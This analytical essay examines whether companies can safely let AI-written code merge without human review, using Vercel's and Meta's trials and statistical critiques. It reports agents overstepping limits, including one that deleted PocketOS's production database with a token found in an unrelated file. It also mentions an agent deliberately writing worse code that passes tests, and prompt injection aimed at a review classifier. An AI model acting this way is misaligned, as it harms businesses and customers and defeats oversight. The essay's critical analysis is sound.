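Agarwal and colleagues analysed 3,100 blog posts, articles and online discussions about code review and found many developers worried about a vicious circle, in which people who skim changes learn less about the code, get worse at reviewing the next change, and so skim more. These are opinions, and developers who write about AI online may not be typical. But a company can test whether its engineers understand the code less by asking someone who didn't write a recent change to explain it, or by tracking how long engineers take to find the cause of an incident. Reverts and incident counts would reveal the lost understanding only after something had gone wrong.

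Human reviewers might also notice if an agent deliberately did poor work. Tests are unlikely to reveal this, because an agent could submit code that passes every test but is much worse than it could have written. A reviewer who knows the project can ask why the agent didn't take an obvious, better approach.

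## Testing a looser rule: the trials at Vercel and Meta

A company can start by dropping code review only for changes that look harmless, such as a new button colour, and keep a human reviewer for the rest. Vercel, which hosts websites, tried this on one of its largest codebases, which contains its marketing site, sign-up pages and customer dashboards. Developers open more than 400 pull requests a week in that codebase, and before the trial a person had to approve each one. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) describes what happened when Vercel changed that rule. Vercel sells AI tools, so it has an interest in a good result, but it published enough figures for outsiders to check its main claims.

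### How Vercel sorted its changes

A classifier built on Google's Gemini model reads the code, title and description of each pull request and labels it high or low risk. Changes to logins, payments, data integrity, security or infrastructure should get the high-risk label. Styling, documentation, tests and features that are still switched off should get the low-risk one. The classifier has to quote lines from the code before labeling, so that it doesn't rely on the title alone. Two fixed rules override it. A pull request that touches 100 or more files is always high risk, and certain protected files always need a person's approval.

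Vercel tuned the classifier to err on the side of caution. It rates 93% of data-integrity changes and 92% of security changes as high risk, so the remaining 7% and 8% could skip review unless a fixed rule applies. The classifier rates only how much harm a change might do, not whether the code is correct. The invoice fix could easily be rated low risk because it is ten lines of date formatting, even if those lines break the shipping labels.

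An attacker could also try to fool the classifier with instructions hidden in the code. Vercel strips out invisible characters and never automatically approves changes from first-time contributors. It says the worst result of a successful attack is one low-risk change merging without review. That is too optimistic, because an attacker would be trying to get a dangerous change labeled low-risk.

The trial had three phases. In the first, the classifier labelled changes without affecting them, and Vercel spent about three weeks adjusting the classifier's instructions until the labels were accurate enough. In the second, the labels appeared as comments on each pull request, with a link for engineers to report mistakes. In the third, low-risk changes could merge with only the agent's approval, though engineers could still ask a colleague for a review.

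Before starting, Vercel decided it would end the trial if the share of changes reverted went above three times its usual 1.7%, if rollbacks of live releases went above 7.2 a week, or if the team's mood turned negative. None of these happened, and the looser rule is now permanent.

### Faster merging and silent approvals

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to merge | 29 hours | 10.9 hours |
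| Pull requests per active author per week | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| Pull requests per reviewer per week | 13 | Just over 5 |
| Wait for a first review, large high-risk changes | 24.7 hours | 9.0 hours |
| High-risk changes approved with little scrutiny | 12.4% | 11.9% |
| High-risk reviews that raised a security concern | 6.3% | 27.2% |

Merge time fell, as expected after removing a wait. The 46% rise in pull requests per author is harder to interpret, because Vercel had no comparison group and developers have more reason to split work into smaller pull requests when each one no longer has to wait for a colleague. Some of the increase may still reflect more work getting done, since a developer who isn't waiting can start the next task. The peak time for merging also moved from mid-afternoon to between 6 and 10 in the evening, which is convenient for developers but means fewer colleagues are around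 to notice a fault.

The most encouraging results were for changes that people still reviewed. Large, risky changes got a first review much sooner, and reviewers raised security concerns roughly four times as often. Part of that increase could come from reviewers repeating the warning that the agent now posts on every high-risk change. Although reviewers had less than half as many pull requests to read, they approved high-risk changes with little scrutiny almost as often as before.

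Vercel calls mandatory review "already theater" and argues that it lost very little by dropping the requirement, because reviewers had approved over half of all pull requests without a comment and 18% in under five minutes. But reviewers can read a change carefully and approve it without commenting, and nearly half of the approvals had comments. Vercel doesn't report how many of those led to a correction. Its figure also covers every pull request, including the high-risk ones that still need review.

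A less prominent number supports Vercel's case better. Reviewers formally requested changes on only 0.9% of low-risk pull requests. At that rate, they would have objected to about 6 of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review, or about 14 if the total used to calculate the 0.9% includes changes that nobody reviewed. But reviewers can also improve code without formally objecting, and about 30% of the low-risk changes that people chose to have reviewed received comments.

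### What no reverts in 671 changes can show

Vercel reverted none of those 671 changes and 2 of the 513 low-risk changes that people reviewed (0.39%). It concluded that skipping review made no measurable difference, which is true, but a trial this small was unlikely to detect one.

If each change has probability p of being reverted, the chance of seeing no reverts in 671 changes is (1 − p)^671. The table gives that chance for several values of p.

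| True revert rate | Chance of no reverts in 671 changes |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 51% |
| 0.2% | 26% |
| 0.39% | 7% |
| 0.6% | 2% |
| 1% | 0.1% |

The result is consistent with a true revert rate of 0.2%, but not 1%. Vercel estimated the highest plausible rate with a standard method, the Wilson interval. For zero reverts in n changes, the interval's upper limit is 3.84 ÷ (n + 3.84), which gives 0.57% here, or 0.6% after rounding. That is below the 1% safety limit Vercel had set. But the safety limit is more than two and a half times the rate for reviewed changes, so it allowed a considerable rise.

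The rate for reviewed changes is even less certain, because it is based on two reverts. The same method gives an interval of roughly 0.1% to 1.4%. If two reverts fell at random among all 1,184 low-risk changes, both would be in the reviewed group about 19% of the time. According to an exact comparison of the groups, skipping review could do anything from eliminating reverts to making them about four times as common.

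To find out whether skipping review doubles the revert rate from 0.39% to 0.78%, Vercel would have needed a much larger trial. The usual formula for the number of changes in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling. With these rates, the formula gives about 6,000 changes per group. At 400 pull requests a week, 12,000 would take 30 weeks even if every one were low risk.

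The groups were not really comparable either. The 513 reviewed changes that Vercel calls a control group were ones that somebody had chosen to have reviewed. Engineers are more likely to ask for a review when they are unsure of their code, so the reviewed changes may have been riskier from the start, which would hide any benefit from the reviews.

Vercel doesn't say how long it watched each change for reverts. At its usual pace, it would probably have merged the whole group in only a few weeks, so the count may not include a fault that surfaced after three months.

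Bates's *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* reports a similar result from the software company Customer.io, which had no production incidents after 500 AI-approved pull requests. Incidents are usually rarer than reverts, so a count of zero is even less informative. If one change in 1,000 caused an incident, 500 changes would still produce no incidents about 61% of the time.

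### A stopping rule that could hardly trip

Vercel was right to set stopping rules before it saw any results, but it applied its main rule to the revert rate for all changes, not just those that skipped review. Suppose 400 changes merge in a week and 232 of them (58%) skip review. At the usual revert rate of 1.7%, Vercel would revert about 7 of the 400. The limit of 5.1% allows about 20, so the rule would trip only after roughly 13 or 14 extra reverts.

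If all the extra reverts came from the 232 unreviewed changes, their revert rate would have to rise by 3.4 ÷ 0.58, or about 5.9 percentage points, before the trial stopped. That would take it from 0.39% to about 6.25%, some sixteen times as high. The rule was probably even less sensitive in practice. Only 57% of the low-risk changes in the trial skipped review, so unreviewed changes must have made up less than 57% of all merges. The headline figure of 58% presumably describes a later period.

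The limit on rollbacks has the same weakness, because it also covers every release. Asking about the team's mood is sensible, but engineers who no longer have to wait for approval will probably be pleased even if the code is getting worse.

### How Meta's RADAR approves changes

Meta's system, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), is far larger. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Meta built it because reviewers were falling behind. Each developer was submitting 51% more changes a month than a year earlier, mostly because of agents, and the average change had about twice as many lines.

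RADAR first checks whether a change is eligible. It excludes open-source code, code covered by American financial-reporting law, and anything that requires an additional review. The other conditions depend on who or what wrote the change.

| Source of the change | Main condition | Default limit on the risk score |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed program that makes the same kind of edit throughout the code | People approve the program once | None |
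| An agent following instructions with a strong safety record | No incidents in the past 60 days, few reverts or rejections | Safest 50% |
| Other AI sources | People approve the source first | Safest 20% |
| A person | A suitable role and a place on an emergency rota | Safest 5% |

Many of the AI-written changes come from RACER, Meta's agent for chores such as deleting unused code. RACER works from runbooks, each a stored set of instructions for one kind of job. RADAR tracks each runbook separately and caps how many of each one's changes can be merged in a day, which limits the damage if a runbook starts producing faulty code. The caps range from 10 to 2,000.

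The risk score comes from a language model that Meta trained to predict which changes will cause an incident. Meta had already used it to let low-risk changes through during busy periods, such as holiday shopping weeks, when some teams would otherwise have frozen their code. RADAR ranks changes by this score and accepts only those within the limit. Organisations inside Meta can choose their own limits, and one effectively ignores the score for bots.

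Using such a score to decide which changes need no review could let dangerous ones through. Engineers at Meta normally review each other's changes, so the model was presumably trained mostly on code that people had already checked. If reviewers reliably correct one kind of dangerous change, that kind will seldom appear in the incident records, and the model may rate it as safe.

An AI reviewer then reads the code itself. It approves a change only if every edit belongs to a category Meta considers safe, such as removing unused code or adding tests, and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. A change with any sign of a bug or security flaw goes to a person. Approved changes from bots merge after a set waiting period, during which a person can still reject them. A developer whose own change passes can merge it immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards. RADAR waives that later review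 only if the change passes stricter checks.

Meta's system, RADAR, is more thorough than Vercel's, partly because it looks for faults as well as judging risk. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR's changes had a third of the revert rate of other changes at Meta and a fiftieth of the incident rate.

### Why safe changes produce impressive ratios

RADAR selects changes that are unlikely to cause incidents, so they should cause fewer incidents than the rest whether or not anyone reviews them. Consider a company where dropping review doubles the number of incidents from safe changes:

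| Incidents per 100,000 changes | People review everything | Safe changes skip review |
|---|---|---|
| Safe changes | 1 | 2 |
| Other changes | 100 | 100 |

After the switch, the company could report that its unreviewed changes cause incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of its other changes. This would match Meta's ratio, even though removing review had doubled the harm from the unreviewed changes.

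The risk score alone could account for much of Meta's ratio. As an example target for the score, Adams and colleagues describe flagging 10% of changes and catching 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% of changes would then contain 40% of the incident-causing ones, so their incident rate would be less than a thirteenth of the flagged changes' rate (40/90 divided by 60/10 is about 0.074). Most of RADAR's limits are much stricter, and it also applies several other filters.

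Adams and colleagues use a statistical test to show that chance doesn't explain the lower rates. That is unsurprising with half a million changes, and the test can't separate the effect of RADAR's review from the effect of choosing safe changes.

They also calculate the rates over all the changes RADAR reviewed, although it merged only 62% of them. Some of the remaining 38% may have merged later with a person's approval. Any that never merged could not have caused an incident, so including them makes the rate look lower. If none of the remaining 38% merged, the incident rate per merged change would be about 1/31 of the rate for other changes instead of 1/50.

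A footnote contains better evidence. Experts at Meta examined every incident by hand and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. This is fairly reassuring, because hindsight tends to make faults look easier to spot. But Adams and colleagues don't give the number of incidents or say whether the experts had any stake in RADAR, and they report no similar examination of the reverts.

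They acknowledge most of these limits. They say that the comparison is "not a causal estimate", that nobody assigned changes to RADAR at random, and that their figures don't measure the value of the reviews RADAR replaced. They also note that developers can fix a fault without declaring an incident, and they describe RADAR's changes as "qualitatively different from the typical human-reviewed diff" (diff is Meta's word for a proposed change). Their conclusion that automation can relieve reviewers "without compromising production safety" therefore goes further than their evidence.

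They report that RADAR cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which is impossible because a time can't fall by more than 100%. They may mean that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, which would be a reduction of about 77%, or that they took 3.3 times as long, which would be about 70%. They also report that review time fell by 35%. Neither figure shows how much RADAR itself sped things up, because simple changes would usually close sooner anyway.

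### Relaxing the risk limit

At one point Meta relaxed RADAR's limit on the risk score from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Most companies will face this decision after a cautious start, but the evidence about it is thin. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR's approval rate was 60.31% after the change, but they don't give the rate before. They ran no statistical test, and they mention that other changes to RADAR may have coincided with the new limit.

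They still conclude that the new limit let more changes through without making the software less safe. They base this on the same two ratios, a third and a fiftieth, calculated over all 535,290 changes from before and after the switch. Combining the two periods could hide a large increase after the switch. If 80% of the changes came before the switch and the incident rate then doubled, the ratio would have gone from 1/60 to 1/30, and the combined figure would still be 1/50.

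Meta could learn much more from the changes that the new limit affected, which fall between the 25th and 50th percentiles of risk. It could compare those that RADAR merged with similar ones that people reviewed. Changes in the safest 25% were eligible under both limits, so their record doesn't help evaluate the decision to loosen the limit.

### PyTorch's GreenLight

PyTorch, an open-source machine-learning framework that began at Meta, now has its own version of RADAR, called GreenLight. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that GreenLight lets an AI reviewer approve pull requests from PyTorch's maintainers.

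GreenLight appears to carry out a plan from PyTorch's (2026) guide to using coding agents, published in May. The plan limited automatic approval to maintainers who already had the right to approve changes to the same files. Its stated aim was to save time on changes that were already easy to review, without lowering the standard for merging.

Restricting approval to trusted maintainers is sensible, but it works best when they have written or carefully read the code. Under PyTorch's guide, people should read every line an agent writes for them. GreenLight removes the second human reader, so an agent's change still has one if the maintainer follows this advice, but may have none if the maintainer skims it.

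To support the plan, PyTorch's guide calls RADAR's approvals inside Meta "good" but gives no figures. Meta has published figures, but they would be of limited help to PyTorch because RADAR excludes open-source code.

### Designing a better trial

Meta has shown that a company can assign code changes to different review rules at random. Over five weeks, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, took the riskiest 5% of Meta's changes and gave a random half an extra reviewer (7,813 changes, compared with 7,981 in the other group). With the extra reviewer, changes received 6% more comments, authors abandoned them 13% more often, and processing time rose by less than half a percent. In another Meta paper, Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues (2025) list randomised safety trials among their methods for studying AI-written patches in code review.

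Paraspatki and colleagues tested the effect of more review, but the same method would work for testing less. The company first identifies the changes that qualify for the looser rule, then randomly chooses which of them must still have a human reviewer. It should keep related pull requests in the same group and stop authors from closing and reopening a change to get a different assignment. Limiting the trial to certain files, as GitHub allows, is a sensible precaution, but comparing those files with the rest of the codebase would have the same problem as Meta's ratios.

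Authors who are excused from review may still ask for one, as many did at Vercel. The company should still compare the groups it originally assigned, as Cui and colleagues did in the Copilot experiments, or it will recreate Vercel's biased control group. The effect is then harder to detect, because the excused group includes some reviewed changes. If skipping review doubles the revert rate but only 57% of the group skips it, the overall rate rises from 0.39% to about 0.61%, and the trial needs about 16,000 changes per group instead of 6,000.

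Choosing at random which changes skip review works well for measuring faults but less well for measuring output. When half the changes skip review, reviewers have more time for the other half, so both groups speed up. A company that also wants to know how much more its developers produce should assign whole teams to the old or new rule.

The company should decide what to count before the trial starts, including what qualifies as a revert, how to tell whether a later fix repaired a fault in the original change, and how to grade the severity of incidents. Otherwise, it could choose whichever outcome looked best. The people making these judgements shouldn't know which group a change came from. Paraspatki and colleagues named their measures clearly, but one was the share of changes whose risk score fell below the high-risk limit. Authors in the group with the extra reviewer could avoid needing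 that reviewer's approval by lowering the score, so a lower score doesn't prove that their code became safer.

The company should track every change for the same length of time. Thirty days would catch many faults, but bug fixes keep arriving for at least six months, and technical debt takes time to slow later work. The company should therefore keep measuring after its initial decision.

Even a good trial may be too small to detect a rise in serious incidents. If one eligible change in 10,000 causes an incident, detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 235,000 changes per group. Meta could reach that number in about three weeks at RADAR's peak rate of 25,000 reviews a day, but Vercel would need more than 20 years.

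Smaller companies can get a faster answer by having people review a random sample of the changes that merged without review. If the reviewers find an important fault in 2% of changes, a sample of 1,000 would yield about 20 faulty changes, compared with about 4 reverts at Vercel's rate of 0.39%. Meta already has some of this evidence, because RADAR lets certain developers merge first and get a review later, but Adams and colleagues don't report what those reviews found.

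The stopping rule should cover only the changes that skip review. With a normal revert rate of 0.39%, a company would expect two or three reverts in 671 changes, and it could stop the trial at the seventh. If skipping review made no difference, this rule would stop the trial by mistake about 2% of the time. If reverts became four times as common, it would stop the trial about 90% of the time. Vercel's rule would have allowed about 42 reverts in the same 671 changes. If reverts only doubled, a limit of seven would still fail to stop the trial about three times in four, so the company needs the full trial as well.

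Some faults are serious enough to pause the trial before there are seven. If an unreviewed change leaks customer data even once, the trial should pause while someone works out whether a reviewer would probably have caught it. RADAR has a similar rule, under which a single incident makes a runbook ineligible until it has gone 60 days without another.

If the trial goes well, the company will probably want to let more kinds of change skip review. It should then run a new trial on only the newly eligible changes, because the earlier ones were those it had judged least likely to need a reviewer.

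## Weighing extra output against extra failures

A trial can tell a company that a looser rule adds 25 merged pull requests and two escaped defects, but not whether that is a good trade. The company also has to decide what a change is worth and what a defect costs. The comparison can be written as a formula:

Net gain = (A × V) + T − (F × C) − D

| Term | Meaning | Do companies usually know it? |
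|---|---|---|
| A | Extra changes merged | Yes |
| V | Average value of an extra change, minus the cost of producing it | Rarely |
| T | Value of the reviewer time saved | Rarely |
| F | Extra escaped defects among all merged changes | Sometimes |
| C | Average cost of an escaped defect | Rarely |
| D | Later cost of the added technical debt | Only through stand-ins such as warnings |

The looser rule pays if the net gain is above zero. Most companies know only A with any confidence.

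Amazon's engineering leaders wrote in an October 2026 memo to the company's software engineers that long-term outcomes are the best measure of value, but that they arrive late and are hard to separate from other trends (Terkowitz, 2026, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*). Amazon has therefore sometimes relied on counts of code changes and reviews, which its leaders call "deeply flawed".

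The cost of producing a change includes the agents' computing bill. In ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026), Jue Wang of the consultancy Bain gives the example of a company spending $200 a month on each of 20,000 developers. That comes to $4 million a month, and the extra changes must be worth at least that much to cover the bill.

A company can overstate the benefits in two ways. If reviewers spend their freed hours writing some of the extra changes, the company should not count both the hours and those changes, because that counts the same benefit twice. The extra merges may also include changes that a reviewer would have rejected, which could have no value or do harm.

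### A break-even example

The illustration below combines figures from different studies. The 25% rise in output is Anthropic's figure for auto mode users. The two fix rates are the ones Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found for people's and agents' merges. Neither source measured what happens when a company drops code review, so the higher fix rate only shows what an increase of that size would mean.

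| | Before | More output, same fix rate | More output, higher fix rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests merged | 100 | 125 | 125 |
| Share that need a fix | 2.34% | 2.34% | 3.68% |
| Fixes needed | 2.3 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Extra fixes | | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| Break-even cost of a defect | | About 43 pull requests | About 11 pull requests |

If the fix rate stays the same, the looser rule is a net benefit unless an average defect does more harm than about 43 pull requests do good (25 ÷ 0.585). If the rate rises to 3.68%, the number of fixes almost doubles and that threshold falls to about 11 pull requests.

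The size of the output gain doesn't affect the break-even cost if the fix rate stays the same, because each extra change carries the same risk as the others. It matters a great deal if the rate rises, because more than half of the 2.3 extra fixes are then for the 100 changes the team would have merged anyway, and the benefit of the 25 extra changes has to outweigh those fixes too. If output rose by only 8%, as it did at the median company in DX's study, the break-even cost would be about 5.

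The terms left out of the table can also change the result. Suppose a typical change takes four hours to write and reviewers used to spend 15 minutes on each of the original 100. Dropping review saves 25 hours, worth about six changes, and raises the break-even cost from 11 to 14. But if the looser rule leaves technical debt that later takes up ten changes' worth of the team's work, the break-even cost falls from 11 to below 7. The original 11 also falls by half if only half of the defects are found in time to be counted.

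The differences are large, and a company could probably defend any of these assumptions. It should therefore publish the break-even cost alongside its estimate of what a defect costs, so that others can see how far off the estimate could be before the decision changes.

### When a few failures do most of the harm

The formula uses the average cost of a failure, which a company can easily get wrong because that cost can vary so much. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports that an outage at Amazon's online store on 2 March 2026 lost about 120,000 orders and another on 5 March lost 6.3 million. An estimate based only on the first outage would have been too low for the second by a factor of more than 50.

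Suppose 999 of every 1,000 defects each lose the value of two pull requests, and the remaining one loses the value of 10,000. The average loss is about 12, slightly above the break-even point of 11, so the looser rule loses value overall. But a company that has seen 50 defects has a 95% chance of having seen none of the severe kind, in which case it would estimate the average loss at two and conclude that the rule clearly adds value. At a fix rate of 3.68%, the company would have merged about 1,360 changes by the time it had seen 50 defects, twice the number that skipped review in Vercel's trial.

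Past data is even less helpful when a failure can't be undone. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that provides software to car rental businesses. According to Aquino (2026) in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the software used for testing. When its credentials didn't match, it tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The founder was still trying to restore service 30 hours later.

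In another case, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season of television. If the report and its headline are right, months of editing were lost, and faster work elsewhere in the company could not recover them. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, lists 188 cases of agents causing damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells protection against such damage. Its list also doesn't show how often the damage happens, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed safely.

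### Different rules for different changes

A company can avoid some of these problems by doing the calculation separately for each kind of change. Suppose 90 of a team's 100 changes affect only the style of its web pages, where a defect cancels out the value of half a pull request, and 10 affect payments, where a defect cancels out the value of 100 pull requests. Output again rises by 25%, and the fix rate rises from 2.34% to 3.68% for both kinds.

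| | Style changes | Payment changes | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes before | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Extra changes | 22.5 | 2.5 | 25 |
| Extra defects | 2.03 | 0.23 | 2.26 |
| Cost of those defects, in pull requests | 1.0 | 22.6 | 23.6 |
| Net gain, in pull requests | +21.5 | −20.1 | +1.4 |

On average, the gains from dropping review for all changes slightly exceed the losses. But the company would do far better by dropping review only for style changes, because the losses on payments changes cancel nearly all of the gains. This is the best argument for sorting changes by risk, as Vercel and Meta do, provided the sorting is accurate.

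Labeling a change "routine" doesn't justify putting it in the safe group. Roda's *When nobody checks the work* describes two failures in November 2026 that began with routine changes. Microsoft's online office services went down worldwide for about a day, and the US Federal Aviation Administration stopped all departing flights for more than four hours. Nobody has linked either failure to AI. The changes were dangerous because so many people depended on the systems, which a reviewer can't judge from the number of lines changed.

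A company shouldn't rely on this calculation for a production database, because the loss from one deletion could exceed the value of every extra change the agents will ever write. It should remove the agents' ability to delete the data, keep backups out of their reach, and have a person approve anything destructive. Destructive actions are rare in ordinary development, so approving them takes little time and barely reduces output.

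Code review would not have protected PocketOS, because the agent acted directly on the company's storage. A permission prompt might have, if somebody had read it, but limiting what the token could do would have been more reliable. A company deciding how much review to keep should first check that it has these limits.

### Who gains the output and who bears the failures

The people who decide to loosen a rule often get most of the benefit. Developers wait less, and managers can report a higher count. When something breaks, the people harmed may be the engineers on call that night, or customers who had no say in the decision. PocketOS's customers, rental companies across the United States, lost a service they depended on because of how another company had set up its agent.

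A company that counts only its own costs will therefore set C too low. Suppose a faulty change charges 500 customers twice. An engineer repairs it in two hours, and the company refunds the money. If each customer spends half an hour noticing the charge and complaining about it, customers lose 250 hours in total, none of which appears in the company's records. The company may bear some of this loss if customers leave, but their leaving is a delayed and unreliable signal of the harm.

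The same problem can arise between teams. It did at Honeycomb, where incident teams had far more incidents to handle as output grew. Companies should give those teams a say in how much review to drop, because they are more likely to know how much damage a defect does.

### When output becomes a target

If a company rewards people for output, A in the formula becomes less reliable too. This is an example of Goodhart's law, and several large companies had this problem in 2026 when they began rewarding the use of AI.

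Many productivity metrics counted tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models read and write. Amazon's internal leaderboard, Kirorank, scored staff on how much they used Kiro, its AI development tool. Tilo (2026) reports in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* that some employees set agents to work on unnecessary tasks to climb the rankings, and that Amazon paid for the computing. Amazon shut the leaderboard down in June and said it had never been a formal or approved tool.

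ABC News reports that Meta ran an internal competition that rewarded token use. *More Code, More Problems*, a summary of reporting by the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, adds that Meta considers AI use in performance reviews and flags engineers who have both low use and low output. By mid-June, Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping how much AI their staff could use, mainly because their bills had grown, according to *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026). A company notices a high token bill much sooner than a rise in defects, so the incentives might have lasted much longer if the waste had been in poorly checked code instead.

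Amazon's October memo shows how hard these counts are to give up. Its leaders warned that using them as targets could raise costs and make the code more complex. But they also said that the counts correlate well with the results that matter, that people who don't adopt AI or raise their output are falling behind, and that engineers may reasonably use the counts when thinking about their careers. An engineer who reads this will probably treat the counts as targets despite the warning. Tilo notes that the memo leaves open whether they affect formal reviews and promotions.

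The correlation may be real, but it could also be a selection effect if Amazon's strongest teams adopted AI first. Uber's figures have the same weakness. *More Code, More Problems* reports that engineers who use AI on at least 20 days a month open 52% more pull requests.

Amazon gives some good advice. It asks managers to check whether the teams that use AI most also deliver more. It also tells engineers to write down where AI doesn't help, and to treat this as a finding rather than a failure. Both give people a way to report that more activity has not produced more value.

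Output targets also give people a reason to resist oversight. If a company rewards developers for the number of changes they merge, a developer gains nothing by reviewing a colleague's change carefully, and a reviewer who sends a change back lowers the author's score. Developers may sincerely report that review is slowing them down, and the merge count will seem to confirm it. A company that wants to use output figures in a decision about review should first stop rewarding people for output.

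### Amazon's return to stricter approval

In March 2026, Amazon imposed 90 days of tighter rules on about 335 of its most critical retail systems, including ordering and payments. Engineers had to get additional approvals, document their changes and pass automated reliability checks. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that a change needed two reviews before it could go live.

The outages on 2 and 5 March led to this decision. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that Amazon had four high-severity incidents in one week, and that the one on 5 March stopped shoppers from checking out or seeing prices for six hours. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, told staff that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the store.

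Whether AI caused the outages is disputed. The Financial Times saw two versions of an internal document for a meeting about them. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, but this reference was removed before the meeting. In a public correction, Amazon said that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI, although some accounts, including *More Code, More Problems*, still present such a rule as fact.

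By Amazon's account, AI contributed to one outage, though the company blames the engineer's mistake and the systems that let it spread. The reference deleted from the draft is a reason to suspect that AI played a wider role, but it isn't a finding from an investigation. There is no public proof that code written by AI caused any of the four incidents.

An earlier dispute was similar. *More Code, More Problems* describes a 13-hour outage of an Amazon cloud service after engineers let Kiro delete and recreate an environment. Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down* quotes Amazon's reply that misconfigured access controls caused the interruption, "not AI". Both accounts could be true, since an agent can only delete what someone has given it access to. For a decision about oversight, whether a second person would have stopped the action matters more than who was to blame.

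The accounts of the March case describe Amazon adding checks, not reversing an earlier decision to drop them, so it is also not a clean test of removing review. A quieter spring would not have proved that the extra approvals worked either. Four severe incidents in a week is unusual, so the following weeks would probably have been better anyway, and Amazon was strengthening other safeguards at the same time. But Amazon sensibly applied the stricter rules to systems where a fault could do the most harm, whether a person or AI had written the code, so it didn't have to settle the argument about AI before acting.

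### What to report, and when to tighten again

Surveys can't settle that argument either. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*, describes a survey of 300 engineering leaders at large companies by Undo, which sells debugging tools. In it, 81% said their organisation had had a production incident linked to AI coding tools in the past six months, and 79% said their releases were no faster than before AI. "Linked" is a loose word, and large companies had outages before AI too. Undo's advice to track defect rates and the time taken to resolve faults is still sound, and a company needs several such measures beside any figure for throughput:

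| Measure | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Time from starting work to reaching users | Whether the extra merges deliver anything sooner |
| Verified fixes within 30 and 180 days, as a rate and a total | Faults that the looser rule let through |
| Incidents by severity, with the number of customers affected | The rare failures that an average hides |
| Time to restore service | How long each failure does harm |
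| Hours spent on debugging and rework | Work that the merge count treats as finished |
| Open security flaws and trends in complexity | Costs that haven't arrived yet |

Thoughtworks also recommends the first-pass acceptance rate, which is how often a team can use AI output with minimal rework. The rate works well while people review the code. Once they stop, almost everything passes the first time, so the rate can't help justify dropping review.

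The company should keep reporting these figures separately for changes that skip review, even after a trial ends. It also needs a permanent stopping rule, because its agents, its staff and the difficulty of their work will all change. The break-even calculation can supply the threshold. With 25% more output and an original fix rate of 2.34%, the gain disappears at these rates:

| Cost of a defect, in pull requests | Fix rate at which the gain disappears |
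|---|---|
| 5 | 5.9% |
| 10 | 3.9% |
| 20 | 2.9% |
| 40 | 2.4% |

If one defect cancels out the value of 20 pull requests, the company should restore review when the rate reaches 2.9%, or 29 fixes in 1,000 changes. Chance alone would produce that many about one time in seven. Most companies can accept this, since a false alarm leads to only a few weeks of unnecessary review. If a defect cancels out the value of 40 pull requests, even a small rise in the rate would outweigh the extra output, and the company would do better to keep its reviewers.

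A company that tightens its rules for a fixed period, as Amazon did for 90 days, should confirm that the fault rate has fallen before loosening them. The engineers who handle incidents should be able to restore review without first persuading the managers who report the output figures.

The rarest failures won't show up in fix rates beforehand, so the company should also act on near misses. When an agent uses a credential from a file that has nothing to do with its task, as the agent at PocketOS did, it has gone beyond what anyone authorised. The company should require human approval for that kind of action from then on, even if nothing broke.
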